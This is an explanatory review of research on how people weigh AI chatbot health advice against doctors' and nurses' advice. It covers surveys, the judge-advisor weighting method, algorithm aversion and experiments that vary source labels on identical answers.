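# How people weigh AI advice against human experts on health decisions

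## What it means to weigh advice well, and how researchers measure it

People who feel ill have always had to weigh their own opinion against someone else's, usually a doctor's, a nurse's or a relative's. Many now also have an answer from a chatbot such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which run on large language models (LLMs), a kind of AI system trained on text. For example, a man whose calf aches after a long flight thinks he has pulled a muscle. The chatbot tells him that a blood clot could cause the same pain and that someone should examine the leg today. A doctor, if he can reach one, may agree with either of them. He has to decide how far to move from his own view and in whose direction, usually without being able to check any of the opinions himself.

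For decades, psychologists have studied how people weigh advice, mostly using human advisers and general-knowledge questions whose answers the researchers could look up. Newer experiments use an AI adviser and ask about symptoms such as a rash or chest pain. They can measure how far people shift their answers towards the advice. They can also measure whether people shift further when the advice is good, though this is harder.

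### How many people ask a chatbot, and what they say about it

KFF (2026), a health policy research organisation, polled 1,343 US adults in February and March 2026 and found that 32% had used an AI tool for advice about their physical or mental health in the past year. Many more had asked a health professional (80%) or used a search engine (68%). Since many search engines now include an AI-written summary in their results, the share of adults who read AI health advice is probably well above 32%. In a second poll, from May 2026, KFF (2026) found that 29% used AI tools for health information at least monthly, up from 17% in June 2024.

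Much of this use concerns decisions. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed chatbot users in June 2026 and found that half had used chatbots to look for the cause of symptoms, 39% to get help with lab results, and 29% to help decide whether to see a doctor or other provider. For some people, the alternative to a chatbot's opinion may be their own guess. Among the AI health users in KFF's March poll, 19% gave the cost of seeing a provider as a major reason for asking an AI, and 18% said they had no regular provider or could not get an appointment.

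Surveys of trust in AI health information seem to disagree because they ask different questions. KFF found that 69% of people who had used AI for physical health advice trusted AI tools "a great deal" or "a fair amount" to provide reliable health information, against 18% of those who had not. *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits*, by Raynes and Maese, reports a Gallup survey from late 2025 in which 33% of recent users trusted the information, 34% distrusted it and 33% chose neither. Only 4% trusted it strongly. Pew used a stricter measure, and according to the trade site DHInsights, just 18% of users called AI health information highly accurate, while 65% of consumers said so of information from providers. Someone who trusts chatbots "a fair amount" could therefore choose neither trust nor distrust in Gallup's survey and not call the information highly accurate in Pew's.

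How comfortable people say they are with AI depends just as much on how the question is worded. A Gallup survey published in November 2026 found that over half of US adults were comfortable with AI making diagnosis and treatment decisions if a clinician could review and override them (Vaidya, 2026, *Patient comfort with AI's clinical decisions tied to provider oversight*). *Patients Trust AI More Than Doctors Expect* (Yesil, 2026) reports that only 36% of primary care clinicians thought their patients were comfortable, about 20 points below the share who were. But Pew figures published two weeks before Gallup's showed 60% of adults uncomfortable with AI in their own care for things like diagnosis and treatment, and only 30% comfortable (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026, *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare*). The explicit right to override in Gallup's question probably explains much of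 the gap, because Pew's respondents also preferred a human to make the final check on most tasks.

A poll cannot show how far anybody's opinion moved, or whether it should have. For that a researcher has to watch the opinion change.

### The judge-advisor experiment

The standard way to measure how people weigh advice is the judge-advisor experiment. A participant, the "judge", gives a first estimate, sees an advisor's estimate, and then gives a final one. Because the researcher controls the advice, they can change one thing about it, such as the source label (what people are told about who or what wrote it), and keep the rest the same. The first estimate is necessary because a participant who ends up agreeing with the advisor might have agreed from the start.

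From the three numbers the researcher computes the weight on advice:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose the man with the sore calf first puts the chance of a clot at 20%. The chatbot puts it at 80%, and he settles on 50%. He has moved 30 points out of a possible 60, so his weight on advice is 0.5. It would be 0 if he had stayed at 20% and 1 if he had moved all the way to 80%. Researchers have used the same calculation to study how general practitioners weigh advice.

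The measure is undefined when the advice matches the first estimate, because the denominator is zero. When the two nearly match, small changes in the final estimate can produce extreme values. For example, a participant who starts at 50, reads advice of 52 and ends at 55 scores 2.5. Researchers commonly drop such cases or cut the values off at 0 and 1, and the choice can shift an average. The measure also doesn't capture when advice makes people surer of an opinion they already hold, because their estimate stays the same.

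An average can also fail to describe anyone in the group. A mean of 0.5 may come from people who all moved halfway toward the advice, or from a group in which half adopted the advice fully and the other half ignored it.

### How much weight an adviser deserves

A weight of 0.5 is neither good nor bad until one knows how accurate the two parties are. In the simplest case there is an exact answer. Assume that neither the person nor the adviser leans systematically high or low, and that their errors are independent, so that knowing one party's mistake gives no clue to the other's. Let the person's errors have variance *P* and the adviser's variance *A*. (Variance is the average squared error; its square root, the standard deviation, is roughly the size of a typical miss.) If the person gives the advice weight *w*, the final estimate has error variance

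(1 − *w*)² × *P* + *w*² × *A*

Setting the derivative with respect to *w* to zero gives the weight that makes this as small as possible:

best weight = *P* / (*P* + *A*)

That is the person's own error variance divided by the sum of the two. If the man's guesses miss with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points and the adviser's with 10, the variances are 400 and 100, and the adviser deserves 400/500, or 0.8. Other weights cost him accuracy:

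| Weight on advice | Standard deviation of the final error, in points |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0 |
| 0.3 | 14.3 |
| 0.5 | 11.2 |
| 0.8 | 8.9 |
| 1 | 10.0 |

At the best weight in the table, the man does better than the adviser does alone, because his own opinion, though poor, still carries some information. Giving the advice too little weight increases his error as much as giving it too much weight by the same amount. A weight of 0.6 would leave him with a typical error of 10 points, the same as adopting the advice outright.

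The same logic applies to three opinions, and each should be weighted in proportion to one divided by its variance. If a doctor and a chatbot both had standard deviations of 10 (an assumed figure, not an estimate) and all three parties erred independently, the doctor's and chatbot's opinions should each get a weight of 4/9 and the man's own opinion 1/9.

The best weight depends heavily on these assumptions. If the adviser overstates risk by 20 points on average and the man does not know it, the best weight falls from 0.8 to about 0.44. Correlated errors can raise it. If the man formed his first opinion by reading the same kind of web page that the chatbot learned from, he shares some of its mistakes, and his opinion adds less. With a correlation of 0.5 and the same standard deviations as before, his first estimate adds nothing, and the adviser should get a weight of 1. For a similar reason,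 a second chatbot that repeats the first one's answer is weak confirmation.

People making health decisions don't know these variances, but researchers can use the formula as a benchmark to compare the weight people gave advice with the weight they should have given it. Overreliance means giving advice more weight than its accuracy justifies, and underreliance means giving it less. A low average weight therefore doesn't prove underreliance, and showing that people "trust AI too much" requires a measure of how accurate the AI was on the questions they asked it.

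### Decisions with only two answers

Most health decisions are choices between actions, such as going to hospital tonight or staying at home, rather than percentage estimates. Researchers who study such choices usually count how often people follow the advice, but that count alone can be very misleading.

Appropriate reliance means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Following wrong advice is overreliance, and rejecting right advice is underreliance. Researchers therefore need to measure both how often people follow right advice and how often they follow wrong advice. Three hypothetical readers illustrate why one rate is not enough. Each chooses between two options, so rejecting wrong advice leads to the right decision.

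| Reader | Follows right advice | Follows wrong advice | Correct decisions if the adviser is right 80% of the time | Correct decisions if the adviser is right 30% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wary | 60% | 60% | 56% | 46% |
| Trusting | 90% | 90% | 74% | 34% |
| Discerning | 90% | 40% | 84% | 69% |

Suppose a new chat interface turns wary readers into trusting ones. With the better adviser, their correct decisions rise by 18 points. But they still follow wrong advice exactly as often as right advice, so they are no better at telling when the adviser is wrong, and they are easier to mislead when it is. On questions where the adviser is usually wrong, the same interface lowers correct decisions by 12 points. A change that frightens trusting readers into being wary has the opposite effects, and it doesn't help them tell right advice from wrong either. Judgment improves when the gap between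 how often readers follow right advice and how often they follow wrong advice widens, as it does for the discerning reader.

In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) summarise earlier experiments and conclude that explanations attached to an AI's answer often increase reliance without making people better at telling correct recommendations from incorrect ones. They also cite evidence that lowering trust can lead people to avoid the system altogether without improving calibration.

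An experiment therefore has to include both correct and incorrect advice. If the AI is always right, everyone who follows it appears to judge well, and the study can detect only underreliance. A study in which the AI is always wrong can detect only overreliance, and its participants may look gullible for a habit that would serve them well with an adviser that is usually right.

In health decisions, the two mistakes rarely do equal harm. An unnecessary trip to the emergency department wastes an evening, while an untreated clot can kill. A person may sensibly follow an urgent recommendation that they think is probably wrong, so the share of correct decisions is an incomplete measure of how well people weigh advice. Zhou and colleagues point out that much of the research on reliance uses tasks with a verifiable answer, whereas people looking for health information often lack the medical knowledge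 to verify what they read. Unless the answer includes a hedge such as "I'm not sure, but", they may have little to judge it by except how it sounds. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the key decision may come earlier, when someone chooses whether to ask an LLM a particular question at all.

In KFF's May 2026 poll, 56% of adults felt confident that they could tell true from false in health information from AI chatbots, compared with 80% for information from a doctor. Confidence was higher among those who used AI for health at least monthly (69%) than among other adults (51%). Regular use may improve people's judgment, or confident people may use AI more often. The poll can't distinguish between these explanations because KFF did not test whether people could tell true from false.

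### Saying, intending and doing

Trust is an attitude, while reliance is a behaviour. Zhou and colleagues take this distinction from earlier work on automation and cite an experiment in which the complexity and uncertainty of a task changed how much people relied on an AI system but not how much they trusted it. Someone may also trust a chatbot and still ring the doctor because the surgery is open and the call is free.

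Many experiments measure intentions by giving participants a written case and asking what they would do. This method is inexpensive and lets researchers study emergencies without putting anyone at risk. But the participants aren't in pain, and they don't have to pay a fee or travel to an appointment. A stated intention to see a doctor tomorrow should therefore count for less than a record of who attended.

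People can act on AI health advice without strongly trusting it. In Gallup's survey from late 2025, only 4% of recent users strongly trusted the accuracy of AI health information, yet 14% said that such information or advice had led them to skip a visit to a provider in the past 30 days. Even if everyone with strong trust had skipped a visit, at least 10% of recent users must have done so without it. The survey does not show that these people were wrong, because some of the visits may have been unnecessary, and following advice to stay at home is overreliance only when the advice is bad. These are also people's own accounts of why they stayed away, which are weaker evidence than observed behaviour.

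Raynes and Maese estimate that about 14 million adults skipped a visit, which is hard to reconcile with their other figures. They found that 25% of adults had ever used AI for health information. If 14% of those users skipped a visit, that is 3.5% of all adults, or somewhat over 9 million people. The 14% figure is therefore safer to quote than the 14 million.

### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

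Long before chatbots, researchers studied whether people give advice less weight because it comes from a machine. The field's terms come from two sets of experiments that seem at first to contradict each other.

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked participants to make forecasts, such as how well business school applicants would later perform. A statistical model made the same forecasts more accurately. Some participants first saw the model's results, including its errors. Everyone then chose whether to tie a bonus to the model's forecasts or to a human's. Those who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it, even when they had also seen it outperform the human. Dietvorst and colleagues called this algorithm aversion.

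Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) used the judge-advisor design. Participants made estimates, such as a stranger's weight from a photograph, then received numerical advice and revised their answers. Everyone received the same advice, but some people read that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from people. Lay participants gave it more weight when it was labeled as an algorithm's, an effect that Logg and colleagues named algorithm appreciation. Professional forecasters gave the algorithm's advice less weight than lay people did, which made their estimates less accurate.

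Much of the conflict comes from differences in how the experiments were set up. Dietvorst's participants were reluctant to use an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, whereas Logg's had seen no mistakes. Logg and colleagues complained in a footnote that other researchers cited Dietvorst's 2015 paper as evidence of how often people use algorithms in general, which it had not studied. The confusion persisted in later research. In *The extent of algorithm aversion in decision-making situations with varying gravity*, Filiz, Judek and colleagues (2023) collected two dozen published definitions of algorithm aversion. Some require that the algorithm be recognisably better than the human, while others count any general dislike of algorithms.

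Filiz and colleagues hold to the strict version, and their experiment included a medical case. Students in a German laboratory played a businessperson choosing between a specialised algorithm and human experts to carry out a service. Each student saw one of six services, including reading MRI scans, driving passengers and picking recipes. The students knew that the algorithm succeeded 70% of the time and the experts 60%, and they earned €4 for a success. Choosing the humans therefore cost them €0.40 on average, whatever the service. Even so, students chose the humans more often for services with more serious consequences.

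That result is uncomfortable for medicine, where the high stakes make it especially important to choose the better adviser. But the students were not in a patient's position. They were buying a service for imaginary customers, not making decisions about their own scans, and they had exact success rates, which no patient gets. The algorithms in these older experiments also produced only a forecast or carried out a task, while a chatbot writes paragraphs, answers follow-up questions and can sound like an unhurried professional.

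The most useful definitions for health advice concern how much weight people give it. Algorithm aversion is giving advice less weight because it comes from an algorithm, and algorithm appreciation is giving it more weight for that reason. Neither is necessarily a mistake. If doctors are more accurate than a given chatbot on some question, a person who can't judge the advice from its text does well to favour the doctor. The same preference becomes underreliance when the chatbot is as accurate as the doctor on that question and the person still gives its advice less weight.

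## The same advice labelled as coming from a doctor, a nurse or an AI

Chatbots and doctors write differently, so a person who prefers a doctor's answer may be responding to the wording or to the source. To separate these effects, researchers keep the text the same and change only the source label.

### Three labels on the same answers

Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024), in *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, ran two online experiments in which participants read the same four short exchanges from what looked like a digital health platform. In each exchange, a layperson asked one question (about giving up smoking, a colonoscopy, agoraphobia or acid reflux) and got one reply. A third of the participants read that a doctor had written the replies, a third that an AI-supported chatbot had, and a third that the two had worked together. Only the joint label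 was accurate, because ChatGPT 3.5 had drafted all the replies and a physician had corrected and expanded them.

The first study had 1,050 participants of about 60 nationalities, 350 for each label. Those who saw the doctor label rated the replies 0.27 standard deviations more empathetic and 0.28 more reliable than those who saw the AI label did. These differences are small. A randomly chosen participant from the doctor group would give a higher reliability rating than one from the AI group about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if the label had no effect (assuming the ratings follow a bell curve).

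Replies with the joint label were rated no better than those with the AI label, and lower than those with the doctor label, by 0.26 standard deviations on empathy and 0.29 on reliability. The label made no difference to how easy people found the replies to understand, so people did not mark down every aspect of a text that involved AI.

For the second study, Reis and colleagues recruited 1,230 people who matched the UK population in age, gender and ethnicity. They found the same pattern. They also asked how willing people were to follow the advice, and willingness was at least 0.31 standard deviations lower under both AI labels.

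Participants could also save a link to the fictitious platform that had supposedly produced the replies. This was the only behaviour measured in either study, and the label had no clear effect on it. The link was saved by 19.3% of participants under the doctor label, 18.5% under the AI label and 22.9% under the joint one. However, saving a link shows curiosity more than reliance. With 410 people per group, the AI label could also have had an effect anywhere from lowering the share by about 6 percentage points to raising it by about 5, compared with the doctor label.

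### A nurse, an "AI nurse" and ChatGPT

*Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice* (Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg, 2026) compared the effect of the source with the effect of what the advice recommends. In July 2025, the researchers showed 1,502 US adults conversations in which a fictional person asked for health advice. Participants read that the adviser was a registered nurse answering through a patient portal, an "AI nurse" trained on medical data, or ChatGPT, presented as a general-purpose tool. ChatGPT wrote all the conversations, and the researchers edited them.

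Two of the scenarios had an intuitive and a counterintuitive version, both meant to be accurate. For high cholesterol, the intuitive advice was to cut down on saturated fat, while the counterintuitive advice was to cut carbohydrates, with full-fat dairy allowed. For chest discomfort, the intuitive advice was to go to the emergency room at once. The counterintuitive advice was to treat acid reflux, because the details of the case made a heart attack unlikely.

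| | Credibility of the advice (1 to 5) | Should the person follow it? (1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Human nurse | 3.53 | 3.36 |
| ChatGPT | 3.21 | 3.22 |
| "AI nurse" | 3.13 | 3.20 |
| Intuitive advice, all sources | 3.46 | 3.40 |
| Counterintuitive advice, all sources | 3.12 | 3.12 |

Participants rated the nurse's advice as more credible than advice from the two AI sources (by 0.32 and 0.40 points), about the same as the gap between intuitive and counterintuitive advice (0.34). When they rated whether the person should follow the advice, its intuitiveness made roughly twice as much difference as its source. The AI described as a specialist was rated no higher than ChatGPT.

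The gap in credibility between intuitive and counterintuitive advice was 0.20 points for cholesterol and 0.48 for chest discomfort. The nurse's advantage did not change detectably between the two topics. Filiz and colleagues, by contrast, found that German students turned to humans more often as the stakes rose. But those students chose between a human and an algorithm, while Landrum's participants each saw only one source.

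Landrum and colleagues take the wider gap as a sign that people rely more on their expectations when the risk is high. The chest scenario can't confirm this, because the intuitive advice was also the cautious advice. A reader who accepted that a heart attack was unlikely could still reasonably prefer the emergency room, because a missed heart attack can be fatal.

The study also measured scepticism about medicine, with items such as "I understand my health better than most doctors do". More sceptical participants rated the AI nurse as more competent (a correlation of 0.18), but they did not rate ChatGPT any higher. They rated the human nurse as slightly less competent (−0.08), though that could be chance. The link between scepticism and lower ratings of her benevolence, which included trustworthiness, was a little clearer (−0.13).

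The correlations are too weak to show that sceptics prefer the AI nurse. Most sceptics still rated the human nurse as more competent, but by a smaller margin than average. Overall, the human nurse scored an average of 5.60 out of 7 for competence and the AI nurse 4.82. A rough calculation from the correlations and the spread of the ratings suggests that the two nurses would be rated equally only by people a little over two standard deviations more sceptical than average, perhaps one or two in a hundred.

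### When the label and the real author differ

Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025), in *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?*, varied both the label and the text of replies to patients, so that the effects of the two could be compared. Physicians had written some of the replies on a public forum, and ChatGPT had written others to the same questions. Replies from each source were labelled as coming from either a physician or AI. Each of 1,454 US participants imagined being the patient and rated one reply from 1 to 5.

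| Real author | Label | Empathy | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Physician | 3.65 | 3.94 |
| ChatGPT | Chatbot | 3.30 | 3.58 |
| Physician | Physician | 2.58 | 3.12 |
| Physician | Chatbot | 2.33 | 2.76 |

Labelling a reply as a physician's raised trust by 0.36 points, whether a physician or ChatGPT had written it. ChatGPT's replies raised trust by 0.82 points compared with physicians' replies, so people still trusted them more when both were labelled correctly.

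The label also gave the same lift to the replies that people rated lower as to the ones they rated higher. A physician's name made readers more accepting in general and did nothing to help them tell a better reply from a worse one. (Better here means better liked. Ruben and colleagues did not score the replies for medical accuracy.)

Sun, Ma and colleagues (2025) found the same two effects with GPT-4. They had the model answer 75 health questions at about the same length as answers from health professionals. The 142 participants in their online survey trusted the model's answers more than the professionals', and trusted answers labelled as human more than answers labelled as AI. Each person saw both labels, which may have drawn attention to the difference.

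The pattern also appears in messages to a patient's own clinic. Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues (2025), in *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages*, surveyed 1,455 people and found that they preferred AI-drafted replies to human-written ones by 0.30 points on a five-point satisfaction scale. Satisfaction was lower when the reply named an AI as its author than when it named a human, but more than 75% were satisfied whoever the author was.

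### Why people mark the AI down

The simplest explanation for the discount is that people expect an AI to be wrong more often. Neither Reis nor Landrum told participants how accurate any source was, so they had to guess, and Landrum's participants rated both AI sources as less competent than the nurse. If so, the discount is an ordinary inference about quality, which was mistaken in these experiments because the text was the same under every label.

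That can't be all of it, because the preference for a human persists when people have accuracy figures in front of them. Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2019) ran a series of studies on medical care from human and automated providers, and proposed a cause that they called uniqueness neglect. This is the belief that a machine will treat a patient as a standard case and miss what is particular about them. They tested it in several ways:

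- People who saw themselves as more unique resisted medical AI more.
- Statistically, the worry about being treated as a standard case accounted for at least part of the resistance.
- The resistance disappeared when the researchers described the AI's care as personalised.
- It also disappeared when the care was for somebody else.
- It disappeared again when the AI only supported a decision that a human provider made.

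The fourth result makes it harder to explain the newer experiments by uniqueness neglect alone. Reis's participants read about other people's questions, and Landrum's judged whether a fictional character should take the advice. If uniqueness neglect were the only cause, the discount should have been small or absent, but it appeared in both experiments. Reis and colleagues mention uniqueness neglect as a possible reason for their result, but they did not measure it. Their participants may have put themselves in the patient's place, in which case uniqueness neglect could still explain the result. Otherwise, something else also contributed.

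Reis and colleagues also suggest that people associate doctors with care and respect and find AI dehumanising, which fits the lower empathy ratings. *Calibrating trust in generative artificial intelligence for clinical communication* describes a similar effect in emotional support. Across nine studies by Rubin and colleagues, people rated identical AI-written replies as more empathetic when they believed a human had written them. But in Reis's first study, reliability ratings fell as much as empathy ratings, and in Landrum's, the nurse's lead over the AI was slightly larger on competence than on benevolence. If a perceived lack of care were the main cause, one would expect the widest gap on questions about care. None of these experiments tested whether making the AI seem more caring shrank the discount, so the evidence for this explanation is only indirect.

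### Adding a doctor

Longoni's last result also seems to conflict with Reis's. In Longoni's study, resistance vanished when the AI only supported a human provider, while in Reis's, adding a doctor to the label made no difference. The wording probably matters. The joint label in Reis's second study described an AI-supported chatbot whose answers a doctor had revised and supplemented, whereas in Longoni's study the human made the decision.

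A check in another experiment suggests that people see an AI with human involvement as mostly machine. *Investigating Whether AI Will Replace Human Physicians* (2025) compared an autonomous AI, an AI with human involvement and a human physician, and asked participants how far each was an autonomous AI. On a scale where lower numbers meant more autonomous, the autonomous AI averaged 2.71, the AI with human involvement 3.20 and the physician 5.52. The rating for the AI with human involvement was less than a fifth of the way from the autonomous AI's to the physician's.

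In *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, Schaffernak, Cecil and colleagues (2026) varied what the AI did for the doctor. Their 489 participants in Germany, mostly in their twenties, imagined being the patient in four eye consultations. The doctor always made the final diagnosis. In one version the doctor used no AI, in another the AI highlighted features in the retinal images, and in a third it also suggested a diagnosis. Trust in the medical decisions averaged 5.28 out of 7 with no AI, 5.37 with highlighting, and 5.00 when the AI also suggested a diagnosis. That last group also worried more that the provider would overlook their circumstances (3.24, against about 2.95 in the other two), as uniqueness neglect would predict.

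Some participants wrote that they wanted the doctor to reach a view before looking at the AI's. Schaffernak and colleagues tested this in a second study with 570 people. When the doctor looked at the images and the AI's output together, trust was about 0.64 points lower if the AI suggested a diagnosis than if it used highlighting. When the doctor judged first, the difference fell to about 0.18 and was no longer statistically significant. The worry about overlooked circumstances shrank in the same way. People seem to want evidence that the doctor did some independent thinking, which a line saying that a doctor reviewed the answer doesn't provide.

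However, in *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, by Reis, Reis and Kunde (2025), 1,276 US adults rated a doctor as less competent, trustworthy and empathetic if the description mentioned any use of AI, even for administration. Their average willingness to book an appointment fell from 3.61 to 3.32 for administrative AI and to about 3.15 for AI in diagnosis or treatment. Schaffernak's participants followed the doctor through a whole consultation and could see what the AI was for, which may be why they didn't mind the highlighting.

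### Which assurances raise acceptance

Researchers at the University of Michigan and Michigan State University studied what makes people more willing to accept medical AI (Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues, 2026, *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*). They asked 3,000 US adults to imagine visiting a clinic about a rash that might be dry skin, psoriasis or scabies. An AI would analyse a photograph and give an initial diagnosis. Each person made six choices, each between two versions of the visit. The versions differed at random in how well the AI performed, whether a clinician was present, who had approved or certified the AI, and what data its developers had trained it on.

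Because the features varied independently, the researchers could estimate how much each one changed the chance that someone would pick a visit, averaged over the other features.

| Feature of the visit | Compared with | Change in the chance of choosing it, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| AI better than a specialist | AI worse than a general practitioner | +32.5 |
| AI about as good as a specialist | AI worse than a general practitioner | +24.8 |
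| AI about as good as a general practitioner | AI worse than a general practitioner | +19.1 |
| Clinician present | No clinician | +18.4 |
| AI trained on data representative of the US population | No information about the data | +11.9 |
| Approved by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | Not approved | +11.1 |
| Certified by the Mayo Clinic, a well-known medical centre | Not certified | +11.1 |
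| Certified by the local hospital | Not certified | +7.8 |

Bracic and colleagues conclude that performance mattered most. That is true across the full range they offered, but the range included an AI worse than a general practitioner, which few people would knowingly pick. Having a clinician in the room adds more than improving the AI from as good as a general practitioner to better than a specialist, which adds 13.4 points.

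The same caution applies to an earlier choice experiment by Longoni's group, in which accuracy ranged only from 81% to 87% and price from $20 to $60. The type of provider influenced choices most, with accuracy a close second. Critics had objected that participants in some of the group's other studies did choose the AI when it was more accurate. Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2020) replied in *Resistance to medical artificial intelligence is an attribute in a compensatory decision* that they had never claimed otherwise. In their view, people are less inclined to choose a provider if it is an AI, but a large enough advantage in accuracy can outweigh that reluctance.

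This is encouraging, because people should be swayed by accuracy. Some of the other Michigan results are less encouraging. Participants treated an AI trained on disproportionately white, male and wealthy people no differently from one with undisclosed training data, even though the task was to diagnose a rash and diagnostic accuracy can vary with skin tone. They may have assumed that the undisclosed data was just as skewed. The clinician's presence protects a patient only if the clinician can catch the AI's mistakes, and Bracic and colleagues warn that clinicians' ability to do so is limited.

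A false assurance would presumably raise acceptance just as much as a true one. Patients rarely hear any of this information in practice, so the experiment shows how they might respond to a claim about accuracy, not whether they can recognise an accurate system. Because every visit on offer used AI, we can't tell from the figures how many people would have preferred a clinic without it.

### Imagined patients and missed labels

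None of the participants in these experiments needed the advice for an illness of their own. They also gave no opinion before reading it, so we can't calculate their weight on advice or convert a drop of 0.31 standard deviations in willingness to that scale. That drop may not change many decisions. In Landrum's study, the average answer to whether the person should follow the advice stayed above 3 under every label, on a scale where 4 meant "definitely yes". Schaffernak's first study found lower trust when the AI suggested a diagnosis but no significant drop in willingness to follow the doctor's advice, although willingness fell in the second.

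Many of the researchers also excluded people who couldn't say which source they had read about. Reis and colleagues excluded 137 people from their second study for this reason. Landrum and colleagues removed such participants immediately and deleted their data. Excluding them makes sense for learning how a label affects people who notice it, but it overstates the label's effect on a population that includes people who don't.

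Excluding participants can also undo the random assignment. Ruben and colleagues kept 1,454 of their 2,484 recruits after several checks. Of those, 978 had seen the physician label and 476 the chatbot label. If the labels were assigned evenly, about 79% of the physician group and 38% of the chatbot group remained. The remaining people in the two groups may have differed in ways that affect trust.

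Two results suggest that these exclusions don't fully explain the discount. Reis's first study excluded only people who didn't finish, and it found about the same effects as the second. When Schaffernak and colleagues repeated their analyses with the people who had failed the label checks included, the drop in trust remained in both studies. The difference in uniqueness neglect was no longer significant in the first study but was still significant in the second, so the evidence for that part of the explanation is weaker.

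Outside an experiment, people who read a chatbot's advice have usually chosen to ask it. Experiments assign the AI label at random, so some of the people who see it would never ask a chatbot a medical question. In KFF's March poll, those who had used AI for physical health advice were far more likely to trust it than those who had not. The AI label may therefore count against advice less among people who use these tools than it does on average in a representative sample.

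The advice was also sound in both main experiments. A physician had checked Reis's replies, and Landrum's counterintuitive advice was meant to be accurate. Landrum and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test clearly incorrect advice, where an AI label would help if it makes readers more careful.

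## Medical answers judged without knowing who wrote them

In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) tested how people treat poor medical advice by showing them AI answers that physicians had already sorted by accuracy. In two of the three experiments, the answers had no source label.

The researchers took 150 questions and doctors' answers to them from HealthTap, a telemedicine platform where registered doctors reply to patients. They had GPT-3 answer the same questions. GPT-3 predates ChatGPT, so its error rate doesn't show how often current chatbots make mistakes.

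Four physicians rated the accuracy of each AI answer as "yes", "maybe" or "no". An answer counted as high-accuracy if no physician rated it "no" and at most two rated it "maybe", and as low-accuracy if most rated it "maybe" or "no". Just over half of the AI answers (56%) were high-accuracy. The researchers picked 30 high-accuracy AI answers, 30 low-accuracy ones and 30 of the doctors' answers. They recruited about 100 people online for each experiment, and each person read ten of these question-and-answer pairs.

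### Ratings without a label

In the first experiment, participants guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer. They were right 50% of the time for doctors' answers, 53% for high-accuracy AI answers and 50% for low-accuracy ones, about the same as chance. Their confidence was close to 4 out of 5 whether they guessed right or wrong.

A second group judged the answers themselves:

| | Doctors' answers | High-accuracy AI | Low-accuracy AI |
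|---|---|---|---|
| Judged valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| Trustworthy (1 to 5) | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Complete and satisfactory (1 to 5) | 3.55 | 4.03 | 3.77 |
| Would follow the advice (1 to 5) | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |
| Would seek medical attention (1 to 5) | 3.42 | 3.56 | 3.66 |

The high-accuracy AI answers scored higher than the doctors' answers on validity, trust and completeness. The low-accuracy AI answers also scored a little higher than the doctors' on every measure, but those differences could be due to chance.

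The comparison between high-accuracy and low-accuracy AI answers matters more for judging whether people rely on AI appropriately. Participants accepted 95% of the high-accuracy answers and 87% of the low-accuracy ones. This 8-percentage-point gap could also be chance, and even if it is real, participants were much more inclined to trust the answers than to distinguish good ones from bad.

The results on intentions are weaker than the researchers' summary suggests. MIT Media Lab's *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*, which covers the version published in NEJM AI in 2025, reports that participants showed a high tendency to follow "potentially harmful medical advice" and to seek unnecessary care. But participants were about as ready to follow the doctors' answers, and neither intention differed significantly between the three kinds of answer. The physicians also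 hadn't rated the answers for harm or decided which patients needed to seek care. The intention questions asked participants to imagine putting the question to their own doctor, so these ratings weren't really free of a source label.

### How bad the low-accuracy answers were

Three ratings of "maybe" were enough to put an answer in the low-accuracy group, even if no physician called it wrong. "Maybe" meant that the information was debatable or depended heavily on the situation.

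The physicians also knew that an AI had written the answers. Shekar and colleagues later had six other physicians rate the AI's and the doctors' answers without knowing the source. On a scale from 3 to 9, they gave the AI answers an average of 8.11 for accuracy and the doctors' answers 8.24, not a significant difference. Three of the original physicians, who knew the source, gave the AI answers 7.00 and the doctors' answers 8.12.

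Both groups scored the doctors' answers almost the same, so the original physicians weren't simply stricter. They may have marked the AI's answers down because they came from an AI, as lay people did in the labelling experiments. If so, some of the answers rated low-accuracy were better than that rating, and the participants who accepted them were less gullible than the paper's title suggests. Alternatively, suspicion may have made the original physicians check more carefully and catch mistakes that the other group missed. That would mean doctors also overlook errors when nothing prompts them to look.

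### Why a label and a text can pull in opposite directions

In the third experiment, the researchers told participants at random that all the answers came from a doctor, from an AI, or from a doctor assisted by AI. Trust in the answers then looked like this:

| Real source | Labelled "doctor" | Labelled "AI" | Labelled "doctor assisted by AI" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 4.15 | 3.87 | 3.75 |
| High-accuracy AI | 4.55 | 4.10 | 4.10 |
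| Low-accuracy AI | 4.09 | 3.93 | 4.01 |

The AI label didn't make readers warier of bad answers in particular. Compared with the doctor label, it lowered trust in the high-accuracy answers by 0.45 points and in the low-accuracy answers by 0.16, and the smaller drop could be chance. Willingness to follow the low-accuracy answers was 3.69 under both labels. If anything, the AI label made readers less discerning, because the gap in trust between high- and low-accuracy answers was 0.17 points, compared with 0.46 under the doctor label. With only about 33 people per label, though, this difference may be noise.

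People rated an answer lower when they thought an AI had written it, but preferred the AI's answers when nobody told them the source. These findings are compatible because Reis and colleagues tested the effect of the label by keeping the text the same, while blind comparisons test the text by hiding the label. Someone using a chatbot reads the AI's text and also knows its source, so their opinion of the answer depends on which effect is larger.

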